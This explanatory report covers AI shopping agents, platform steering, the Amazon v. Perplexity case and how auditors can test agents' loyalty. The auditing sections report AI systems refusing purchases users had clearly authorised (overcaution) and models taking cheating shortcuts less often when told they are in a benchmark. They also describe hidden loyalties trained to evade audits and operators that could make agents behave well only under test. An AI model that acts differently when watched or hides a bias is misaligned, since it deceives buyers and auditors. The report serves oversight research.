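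When Amazon began testing Buy for Me, it restricted the feature to items that its own store didn't sell, and Shop Direct still works that way. If Amazon stocks the commuter's headphones at $179 and another shop has them for $155, Buy for Me won't buy the cheaper pair for her. She might still learn about it, because Amazon says its shopping guides compare prices across the web, but she would have to buy it herself.

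Amazon currently takes no commission on Buy for Me orders, according to FirstPier's merchant guide, *An Essential Guide to Amazon Shopify Direct Selling*. In its own store, it earns money from both sales and advertising, and brands that already advertise there are automatically eligible to appear in conversations with Alexa for Shopping. One kind of ad invites shoppers to start a conversation about a product, and Amazon Ads reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with one continue talking about that brand. Since June 2026, owners of an Echo Show, Amazon's smart display, have been able to order a Papa Johns pizza without leaving the ad. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes Alexa suggesting a large pepperoni based on its record of the customer's favourite toppings.

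Amazon discloses more about how it ranks ads than about how its assistant ranks other results. In response to a Federal Trade Commission complaint about its ad auctions, Amazon said it considers relevance as well as price, and that about 92% of the ads it places do not come from the highest bidder. On the Echo Show, a request for product recommendations brings up both sponsored and ordinary results, according to Amazon Ads. The help page *About Alexa for Shopping* explains what the assistant remembers and how customers can review that information, but not how the assistant ranks products. On some product pages, customers can tap "Why you might like this" for a personal explanation, but it covers only that product.

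Google announced Universal Cart in May 2026 and planned to launch it in the United States that summer. The cart holds items from many shops, and a user can add to it while searching, chatting with Gemini, watching YouTube or reading Gmail. It checks for price drops, warns her if two computer parts won't work together, and suggests alternatives. It also has information about her loyalty schemes and the perks of her payment cards. Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) lists Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and some Shopify merchants as the first to offer checkout through the cart.

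Google announced no commission on these sales, but it earns money from advertising. In *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), it tells brands that shoppers will soon be able to buy directly from some of their ads. Google doesn't explain in either announcement how the cart picks the alternatives it suggests. Its temptation is more like Trivago's than Amazon's, because it has no headphones of its own to sell in the cart but does have advertisers who want to be seen.

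### She can leave the agent and stay in the store

A platform that bundles an assistant with its marketplace can lose less when a buyer catches it steering her. An independent operator that expects $300 in future profit from a buyer loses all of it if she leaves. A buyer who gives up on a marketplace's assistant will probably go back to the marketplace's search box. Suppose the marketplace also expects $300 from her and would still earn $280 of it through search. It would lose only $20, so steering her for an extra $7.60 is profitable as long as the chance that she notices and gives up the assistant is below 38%. The limit for the independent operator was 2.5%.

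A marketplace can also gain more from steering. An agent that takes commissions from several shops gains only the difference between one commission and another. A marketplace that charges sellers 12% earns $18 on a $150 pair of headphones, and nothing if its agent sends the buyer to a shop outside the marketplace.

Many users will never compare the bundled agent with another one, because it is already there. Companies place a high value on being the default. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case against it. Amazon and Google don't have to pay anyone to put an agent in their own search bars.

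The bundled agent may also be better at the job because it has data that rivals lack. Amazon gives the example of a customer who types a dishwasher's error code into the search bar. The assistant knows which dishwasher she owns from an earlier conversation on her Echo, so it can tell her what is wrong. An outside agent would have to ask which model she owns. This advantage means the platform can steer her purchases to some extent and still serve her better than a loyal agent that knows nothing about her. If its knowledge of her is worth $15 on a purchase and its steering costs her $10, she is still $5 better off.

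Some of what a buyer tells her agent would be valuable to a seller. Alavi and Nozari needed a separate agent to guess a buyer's limit from the way her agent shopped, but a customer who asks Alexa to buy headphones at $150 has told a company that sells headphones what price would get her to buy. If Amazon looked at a thousand such requests and found few below $150, it would know there was little point in going below that price. There is no evidence that Amazon uses the requests this way, and a buyer's own agent would not be expected to pass such information to a seller.

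### Do platforms favour their own products?

A platform engages in self-preferencing when it steers users towards its own products or services. The best-known case concerns Google's price-comparison service. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing that service at or near the top of its search results while its algorithms demoted rival services. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page. The Commission found that traffic to some rivals dropped suddenly, by 85% in Britain and up to 92% in Germany.

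The Commission had evidence that moving the first search result to third place cut its clicks by about half, so clicks depended on position as well as relevance. Users might also have preferred Google's service. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's fine against Google in 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld it in 2024.

The US Federal Trade Commission had reached a different conclusion about similar conduct. It closed its investigation in January 2013, finding that Google could plausibly justify the changes to its results page as improvements for users, even though they hurt some rivals. The two regulators applied different laws and considered somewhat different questions. Neither measured whether shoppers paid more, or how much. The lost traffic is strong evidence that a platform can redirect buyers, but weaker evidence that doing so harms them.

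In 2021, The Markup, a news organisation, examined how Amazon ranked its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, in 3,492 popular searches. Amazon's own brands and products exclusive to Amazon made up about 6% of the products in the sample but held the first position in nearly 20% of the searches. They could have ranked first so often because they were cheaper or more popular.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) dealt with part of that objection in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*. They used a browser extension to record the search results that a panel of shoppers saw, and compared Amazon's brands with products similar on the measures they could observe. Amazon's brands still ranked higher. Their advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one that sellers could buy by sponsoring a product. Shoppers may also prefer Amazon's brands for reasons the data don't record, such as fewer returns.

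In a later field experiment, the same economists hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers, who switched mostly to comparable products, so the higher ranking probably did most shoppers little harm. Amazon's brands are also a small business, which the company put at about 1% of its sales in 2019. Fees and advertising give Amazon a broader reason to steer shoppers than its own brands do. All these studies looked at pages of search results, where the shopper still chooses, and Alexa for Shopping may rank products differently.

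### An honest assistant can still leave a buyer worse off

Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, find that some buyers could lose even if a platform ignored its own earnings and its assistant ranked products perfectly. This is because the assistant changes what they compare, and sellers change their prices in response.

Their model has three products, of high, middle and low quality. The platform hosts two of them and earns a commission on their sales, while an outside shop sells the third. Without AI, buyers see only the two hosted products. An AI assistant can reach all three and lets each buyer choose between the two that are best for her. An AI agent instead picks the best product itself and asks her only to approve the purchase.

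A buyer's true gain from a product is θq − p, where q is its quality, p is its price and θ is what she would pay for each unit of quality. When she compares two products herself, she pays too much attention to whichever differs more in proportion, quality or price. If price stands out, she chooses as if her gain were

δθq − p

where δ is a number between 0.5 and 1 that shrinks the value of quality.

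These invented figures follow that rule. The platform hosts the best headphones, with a quality of 3, and the cheapest, with a quality of 1. The assistant brings in a middle pair from outside, with a quality of 2. The buyer would pay $100 per unit of quality, and δ is 0.8.

| | Worth to her | Price | True gain | Gain as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair, without AI | $300 | $200 | $100 | $40 |
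| Cheapest pair, without AI | $100 | $50 | $50 | $30 |
| Best pair, with the assistant | $300 | $190 | $110 | $50 |
| Middle pair, with the assistant | $200 | $105 | $95 | $55 |

Without AI, a buyer chooses the best pair and gains $100. With AI, the assistant correctly ranks that pair first, and competition has made it $10 cheaper. But its price looks high next to the $105 pair, so she switches to the middle pair and gains only $95. Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox". Buyers as a group still gain in these cases, because other buyers gain more from lower prices than buyers like her lose.

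Prices don't always fall, however. If the platform hosts the best and middle products, the assistant brings in the cheap one, and both hosted prices can rise. The middle seller has to charge everyone the same price. Suppose 100 customers will pay $110 for its headphones and another 40 will pay only $70. If the headphones cost nothing to make, as the model assumes, the seller earns $11,000 by charging $110 and $9,800 by charging $70. It therefore charges $110 and loses the other 40 customers to the cheap product, even though the assistant still shows them the seller's headphones.

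An agent that chooses for the buyer prevents her from giving quality too little weight, but it can also raise prices. Buyers who fixate on price force sellers to keep prices down, and an agent that gives quality its full weight removes that pressure. In the model, no AI design is better for the platform than supplying such an agent and hosting the two better products. Yet both the platform and buyers as a group can end up worse off than they would be under the platform's best arrangement without AI.

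This theory has no data behind it, and its AI is much better than any real one. The AI knows exactly how much each buyer values quality and has no biases, whereas the agents in the ACES tests favoured the top row. The result is most useful as a warning about how to judge a platform's assistant. An inspector could check that the best product was listed and ranked first, or that prices had fallen, and find nothing wrong.

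### What the buyer gets from a bundled agent

Bundling the agent with the store is convenient because the platform already has the buyer's address and card. Agents failed often in Visa's shopping test, so a buyer might reasonably prefer one that works reliably in a single store to one that puts the buyer's interests first but makes mistakes such as ordering the wrong size.

The buyer also has to trust fewer companies when the platform supplies her agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon told reporters Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage and can't see them. Perplexity, an AI search company, faces a class action over its Comet browser, which has a built-in shopping agent. *Perplexity hit with class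 action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that the dispute is about whether a setting that controls access to users' browsing history works. Neither allegation has been proved, but each additional company with access to an account could mishandle it.

If the wrong headphones arrive, a buyer who used Amazon's agent to order from Amazon has one company to complain to. If she used an outside agent, the shop and the agent's operator can blame each other. Amazon loses the advantage of being the single point of complaint when its agent buys from another shop through Buy for Me, because that shop handles returns and customer service. Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses such disputes by keeping a tamper-proof record of what the buyer authorised, which she and the shop can both consult. This record would be just as useful with an independent agent.

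A large store also has a reputation to protect. The $20 at stake in the earlier example assumed that one buyer quietly stopped using the assistant. A newspaper investigation could make her distrust the whole store, which would put much more of the $300 at risk. Amazon's assistant already gives up some short-run sales, for example by showing a customer that the headphones were cheaper last month. But reputation protects the buyer only against steering that someone can detect, and she can see a price history much more easily than she can spot bias in a shortlist.

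These benefits are strongest when the buyer could choose another agent but prefers the store's. If the store keeps other agents out, she can't make that choice, and the store has less reason to earn her trust.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Browsers normally send each website a line of text that identifies the browser, and Perplexity declined to send one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but neither worked.

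On November 4, 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported. The main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon had a helpful precedent from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 2016 the court held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

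On March 9, 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. She thought Amazon was likely to win, though she called it a close question. Customers had permitted the agent to use their accounts, but Amazon had not. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

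The two companies disagreed about Amazon's motive. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). According to FindLaw, Amazon denied that advertising was the reason and said it feared a "degraded shopping experience". Both concerns could be real, because an agent that goes straight to the right headphones skips both the ads and the recommendations based on the customer's past orders.

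The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity on August 4, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains why. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. When she asks for headphones, the agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only her browser exchanges data with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the agent's help, and that Perplexity does not. The agent couldn't be the one gaining access either, because the law applies to persons and the agent is a tool, "however advanced".

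The court was also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly. If Perplexity's conduct counted as hacking, its customers might be criminally liable for helping. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon also argued that Comet's agent might not find its user the best price or product. The court considered this evidence of harm weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The concern is reasonable for any shopping agent, including Amazon's.

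Later in August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, and eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin reports that Amazon claims Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the judges. If the accusation concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, Amazon is disputing the fact that decided the appeal.

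### What Amazon can still do

The ruling took away one legal option, at least for now. The court was assessing which side was likely to win, not deciding the case, and its ruling covered only the CFAA and a similar California law.

Amazon can still rely on its contracts. The court said in a footnote that its decision did not stop Amazon from enforcing its terms of service, and Constantin describes both the amended complaint and the block on Muse as based on contract law. In an earlier case, hiQ, a data company, persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public data from LinkedIn probably did not violate the CFAA, but LinkedIn then won on its user agreement. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A contract claim is awkward for a shop, though, because the people who agreed to its terms are its own customers. Amazon could also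 try claims of trespass or of interference with its business.

Comet won because Perplexity's agent reached Amazon through the customer's computer. The court suggested that the result could be different for an agent that contacts the shop directly from its operator's servers, or for one that acts more independently of the user. Where an agent runs has little to do with whether it steers the buyer or serves her well, but the ruling gives companies a reason to build agents that work through the user's own machine.

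The ruling does not require Amazon to let agents in. Amazon began blocking Muse less than two weeks after the court refused to reconsider, and Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions the users had accepted. A shop can block any outside agent it can recognise unless lawmakers give such agents a right of access.

Amazon's spokesperson said outside applications should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Modern Retail (2026) found five merchants unhappy that Amazon had listed their products through Shop Direct and Buy for Me without their permission. One of them, Chua, had been receiving orders from Amazon's agent and had to email Amazon to opt out. Amazon's agent can therefore shop at a small merchant's store until the merchant objects, while other companies' agents need Amazon's permission to shop at Amazon.

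## Can a buyer check whose side the agent is on?

A buyer whose agent orders the $179 headphones can check the price, the delivery date and the sound. To check the agent's loyalty, she would also need to know which pairs it rejected and which one it would have picked if no seller had paid its operator. The operator may have a record of the rejected pairs, but there is no record of what the agent would have picked without the payments, because it never made that choice.

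Chance makes a single purchase even less informative. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so a loyal agent choosing between two closely matched pairs might pick each about half the time. Suppose a commission raises the more expensive pair's share from 50% to 55%. If a buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her agent is steering her, seeing it pick that pair should raise her estimate to only about 52%. Her own impression of the deal won't help much either, since people in Anthropic's office market rated the weaker agent's deals as fair as the stronger one's.

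### The paired audit

An auditor can estimate the choice that never took place by repeating the purchase many times. A paired audit repeats the same request while changing only who pays the operator, and compares the choices. For headphones, it could work like this:

1. The auditor picks two pairs similar enough that a loyal agent could reasonably choose either. She fixes everything the agent will see about them, including prices, descriptions and reviews.
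2. She collects several hundred requests, worded as real buyers would word them.
3. She gives each request to two fresh copies of the agent. For one copy, the maker of pair A pays the operator an 8% commission. For the other, nobody pays.
4. She shuffles the listings in the same way for both copies and runs them at about the same time, so that neither position nor an update to the model can explain a difference.
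5. She compares how often the agent chose pair A with and without the commission.

The auditor has to change who pays and see whether the agent's choice changes, because agents can favour a brand that pays nothing. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a test with sets of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. In each set, one name was real, such as CeraVe, and nine were invented. The real brand won all 670 trials, whereas choosing evenly among the ten would have given it about 67 wins. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search ranks the same product page lower under an invented brand name than under the real one.

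An auditor who saw an agent keep choosing Sony would therefore learn nothing about commissions. Comparing how often the agent chooses Sony with and without a payment removes the effect of the brand's fame. But a brand that is already chosen every time can't be chosen more often when it pays, so the two pairs need to be closely matched.

### How many purchases an audit needs

The smaller the effect of the commission, the more trials the auditor needs. Auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of trials in each arm, meaning with or without the commission, is then roughly

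n = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two shares of sponsored picks. The 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of significance and power. Statistical software has ready-made commands for such calculations, such as Stata's *power twoproportions*.

| Lower share of sponsored picks | Higher share | Trials needed in each arm |
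|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | About 9,800 |
| 50% | 55% | About 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | About 385 |
| 50% | 70% | About 90 |
| 1% | 47% | About 10 |

The last row uses the rates that Maier and colleagues recorded with and without a user's request for a neutral table. They varied the request, not the payer, but the row shows how few trials it takes to detect a blatant difference. The formula is unreliable for such small samples, so 15 trials would be safer than ten.

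A buyer who made three purchases a week through her agent would need 20 years to complete both arms of the test comparing 50% with 55%, even if she could control who paid. An organisation could run the same test in a day for about $310, assuming each trial cost 10 cents.

Steering on this scale is hard to detect but profitable for the operator. In the earlier example, each steered buyer lost $20 and the operator gained $7.60. If the operator steers an extra 5% of a million purchases, it earns $380,000 and buyers lose $1 million. That loss averages $1 per purchase, so no single buyer has much reason to pay for an audit. Regulators, consumer groups and researchers can detect subtle steering because they can run thousands of trials on behalf of all buyers.

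The table assumes that trials are independent, but repeated answers to one prompt are not. Żatuchin (2026) warns in *The Dice Roll Method* that such answers contain less information than the same number of independent answers would. The paper reanalyses five studies of AI brand recommendations, using a reliability score that compares real differences between questions with random variation. Five runs of each of 250 different questions gave a score of 0.96 out of 1, while five runs using five wordings of one question about Valentine's gifts gave 0.27, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.52.

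No fixed number of runs therefore suits every audit. Żatuchin recommends a small pilot, followed by four times as many runs per question as the ratio of random variation to variation between questions. (Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using this protocol. The paper's first version also recommended fixed numbers based partly on synthetic data, which a correction withdrew.)

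In a paired audit, each request appears in both arms, so most differences between requests cancel out. But a commission may influence the agent more when a request is vague than when it is precise. An auditor therefore learns more about how an agent treats its users from a thousand different requests than from a thousand copies of one.

### Payments, profiles and updates

An outside auditor usually can't change who pays the operator. If she writes a commission into the agent's instructions, as Wu and colleagues did, she tests only the model. She could wait for a shop to join an operator's commission scheme and compare the agent's choices before and after, but the shop might change its prices at the same time. She could also open a test shop and pay commission on only some of its listings, if the operator allowed it. A regulator with the legal power could order the operator to stop payments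 from affecting a random half of requests.

Personalisation can hide steering from an auditor who uses new accounts. Suppose an operator steers only the one buyer in ten who never checks prices, and its agent gives her the sponsored pair every time instead of half the time. Across all buyers, the sponsored share rises from 50% to 55%, so an auditor who samples buyers at random needs about 1,560 trials per arm. An auditor who knew which buyers to test would need about ten. If the test accounts all look like careful shoppers, the auditor may find nothing. It helps to recruit real shoppers, as economists did when they studied Amazon's brands, but real accounts differ in many ways besides who pays.

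An audit can also go out of date without warning. Żatuchin notes that companies can change how they run a model, including its safety filters, without changing the version number. In trials by Maier and colleagues, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, whereas they calculated that the original study implied about 71%. They think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Some of the gap may come from the methods, since the 71% comes from a fitted formula and the 45% from a direct count. Running both arms of an audit at the same time keeps updates from distorting the comparison, but the result still describes the agent only as it was that day.

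### When the agent recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test. An operator could, for example, similarly program a shopping agent to ignore commissions whenever hundreds of new accounts ask for headphones. A language model might also behave differently in a test without being programmed to.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. All 12 are now several months old, so the latest models may be better still.

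Recognising a test matters only if the agent then acts differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment.

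Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if being tested made them behave better. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line disclosed both that there was a benchmark and what it measured.

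Anthropic's tests suggest that this awareness affects what models do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% or less for three earlier models. But Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes evaluation awareness as the blind spot of any instrument that measures behavior.

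None of this work involved shopping, but it suggests that an auditor should be especially careful not to reveal her interest in commissions. Both arms of a paired audit look equally like a test, so recognizing the test shouldn't by itself make the agent behave differently between them. An agent that suspected an audit could, however, ignore commissions in both arms and so hide a difference that would otherwise appear.

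Tests built from real conversations are harder for an agent to recognise. OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses past conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model will behave once released. The same method could replay real shopping requests with different payers, but outsiders would need the operator's help because the operator holds the conversations.

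### Logs, second opinions and published accounts

A buyer can see from a log which shops the agent searched, which headphones it found and what it paid. That is enough to expose crude steering, such as never searching shops that pay no commission. Goodman (2026), *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, examines a draft US bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require providers to keep real-time records of their agents' actions and show them to users. Goodman, a law professor, points out that providers cannot yet reliably record why an agent acted. An honest mistake about what the buyer wanted may also be hard to distinguish from favouritism.

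The operator writes the log, so the operator could also leave things out. A digital signature on each entry would reveal later changes, but not what was left out from the start. Logs are more useful to an auditor than to a buyer, because thousands of them can show that an agent keeps passing over cheaper pairs that suit its users equally well.

A buyer can get a second agent's opinion in seconds. If the second agent finds the same headphones for $155, she has proof of a better offer, whatever either agent's motives. If it picks the same pair at the same price, she learns less, because both agents may run on the same model, earn commissions from the same sellers or favour the same famous brand. If they pick different pairs, one may be disloyal, or they may have understood "noisy train" differently.

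Asking the second agent to shop is more useful than asking it to judge the first agent's answer. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge that looks for commercial manipulation, such as decoys and advertising disguised as casual product mentions. One warning sign is recommending a single product instead of a balanced set. The judge might therefore flag a loyal agent that names only the best headphones, and clear a disloyal one that offers three plausible pairs that all carry a commission.

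*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) suggests combining several answers to filter out promotional content. That could work if the promotion appears in only some of them. But if the agent has been instructed to favour a sponsor, all its answers are likely to share the bias.

Published revenue sources show whether the operator has a reason to steer the buyer, but not whether it does. Genasci Smith and colleagues found no requirement for developers and operators to disclose such conflicts of interest, and no standard way to do so. If independent accountants confirmed that an operator earned nothing from sellers, the buyer could rule out commissions as a motive for the period they examined, but not a bias from the developer's training. An auditor can use a list of who pays the operator to choose which sellers to check for favorable treatment.

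### Open weights and attested hardware

With an open-weight model, an auditor can download a copy, keep it unchanged and run as many paired audits as she can afford. The operator can't update her copy or notice that she is testing it. But the results apply only to the model. *Advertising in AI systems* points out that commercial bias need not come from the weights and can change over time. An operator can add it through the system prompt, the choice of shops or the ranking software. The buyer also can't tell whether the operator is running the published model.

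A buyer can answer that last question with hardware attestation. A processor with this feature calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. The buyer's device then compares the fingerprint with a published one. If the fingerprint covers the model, the system prompt and the ranking code, a match shows that the operator hasn't swapped any of them. A match doesn't show what the developer trained the model to favour, or whether the listings that reached the agent were complete.

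Attestation is therefore most useful with an audit. Suppose researchers test a version of the agent in March and find no steering. If a buyer's device confirms in June that the same version is handling her order, the researchers' result still applies to the software she is using. Without attestation, she has to take the operator's word that the software hasn't changed.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

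A developer could train a model to favour certain sellers without leaving any instruction for an auditor to find. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover this kind of hidden objective. It trained a model using a flawed reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams of auditors then investigated the trained model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

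The auditors' success depended on the methods available to them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, summarise the auditing exercise as showing that tools for reading a model's internal activity could recover hidden objectives. An ordinary buyer can do little more than ask the model about its objective, and asking never worked when the auditors had a realistic level of access.

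A later study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), covers many more models. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

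With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The rate rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the target model's internals helped with some models but did not beat the best outside testing. One of them, which tried to push the model towards honesty, lowered the rate to 22.3%.

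Detection depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and most of that benefit disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A developer that wanted to hide a commercial bias could presumably choose the method that is harder to detect.

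An auditor looking for paid steering has an easier task in some ways, because she knows the likely motive and can count purchases instead of guessing at an objective. But she can still miss a bias that appears only in rare circumstances. Lamerton and Roger found that outside testers did not reliably detect a model's secret favouritism when they didn't know whom it favoured, and detected little even when told.

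*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to report their own hidden objectives. The technique doesn't require reading the model's internals, but it does require training the model. A shopper can't train a company's closed model without the company's cooperation.

### Can anyone certify loyalty?

Stanford University and Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, are trying to help buyers compare the loyalty of AI agents. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes plans for an open, neutral service that would rate agents on both care and loyalty. Consumer Reports' *CR Innovation Initiative* says the organisation and its partners will test benchmarks for a duty of loyalty, and its *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes work on demonstrations that would make loyalty visible to ordinary users. Consumer Reports has also discussed with the GliaNet Alliance, which has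 a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries, how to reward loyal agents in the market (Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*).

The Stanford project has commissioned a working test. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. The model's instructions spelled out its duties to the user. An AI judge passed the model on 33 of the consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In most of the failures, the model was too cautious, as when it refused a purchase that the user had clearly authorised.

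Only three scenarios tested whether a payment influenced the model. It passed all three, but that is very weak evidence, because a model that failed such tests 60% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing three in a row. The instructions also listed the model's duties, so the test shows what a model can do when told to be loyal, not what a commercial agent does under its operator's instructions.

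One of the sample scenarios has a more basic problem, because an agent can pass it without being loyal to the buyer. A user wants a 55-inch television for under $800, and the agent earns a 3% commission on certain sales of Samsung televisions or through Best Buy. The agent can pass by recommending the best television and disclosing the commission, or by excluding every option that pays commission and explaining why. If the best television pays commission, the second answer deprives the buyer of it. A paired version would run the same request with and without the commission and check that the recommendation stayed the same.

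Greenwood says the test does not certify any agent as loyal. Its scenarios and code are public, so other researchers can add cases or test newer models. Greenwood also surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. The test therefore includes a sample contract with duties specific enough to check, such as disclosing any payment that influences a recommendation.

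Certificates could soon have legal weight under the draft AI AGENT Act, which would let the Federal Trade Commission recognise independent certifiers. Goodman explains that their approval would create a presumption in the provider's favour in court, which the other side could rebut. A weak test would then both mislead buyers and help a disloyal operator defend itself. A certifier would need to see the operator's real payments, test without warning and repeat the test after updates. If the operator chose and paid the certifier, the certifier would have a reason to favour the operator over the buyer.

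## Who could build a loyal agent, and who would pay for it?

An agent that earns nothing from sellers still costs money to run, and the obvious person to pay for it is the buyer. OpenAI already sells something close to this with Dots, personal agents within ChatGPT that can browse, send emails and buy things. They launched in September 2026 on a $100-a-month plan and reached the $20 plan on December 2, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI takes no cut of what they buy through its payment service, ChatGPT Wallet, at least "to start", according to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026).

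One use that OpenAI advertises would make little sense for a company that relied on commissions. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the store's price-match policy and, once she approves, requests a refund.

### Six possible builders

| Builder | Who pays | What the payment rewards | What could corrupt it | Does it exist? |
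|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription company | The user, every month | Renewals and low running costs | Adding commissions, skimping on searches | Yes, OpenAI's Dots |
| Firm that takes a share of savings | The user, per purchase | A big gap between some reference price and the final price | Inflated reference prices | For household bills, e.g. Rocket Money |
| Consumer organisation or cooperative | Members and donors | Members' trust | Affiliate commissions | Comparison services, e.g. Which? Switch |
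| Employer or bank | The employer or bank | Keeping staff or customers | Referral fees, pushing its own loans | Energy switching in Santander's app |
| Public body | Taxpayers | Very little | Tight budgets, lobbying by sellers | Energy comparison, e.g. Australia's Energy Made Easy |
| Users running open-source software | The user, in running costs and time | Nothing, since nobody sells the service | The model's training, add-ons written by strangers | Yes, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent |

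A consumer organisation may still take sellers' money. Which?, Britain's best-known consumer organisation, earns an affiliate commission if readers click a retailer's link and buy something, as it discloses in *Is energy auto-switching right for you?* (Ingrams, 2020). Members of a cooperative have more control, because they own it and can replace its managers. But a cooperative can't easily raise money from investors who want a large return, and agents are expensive to develop.

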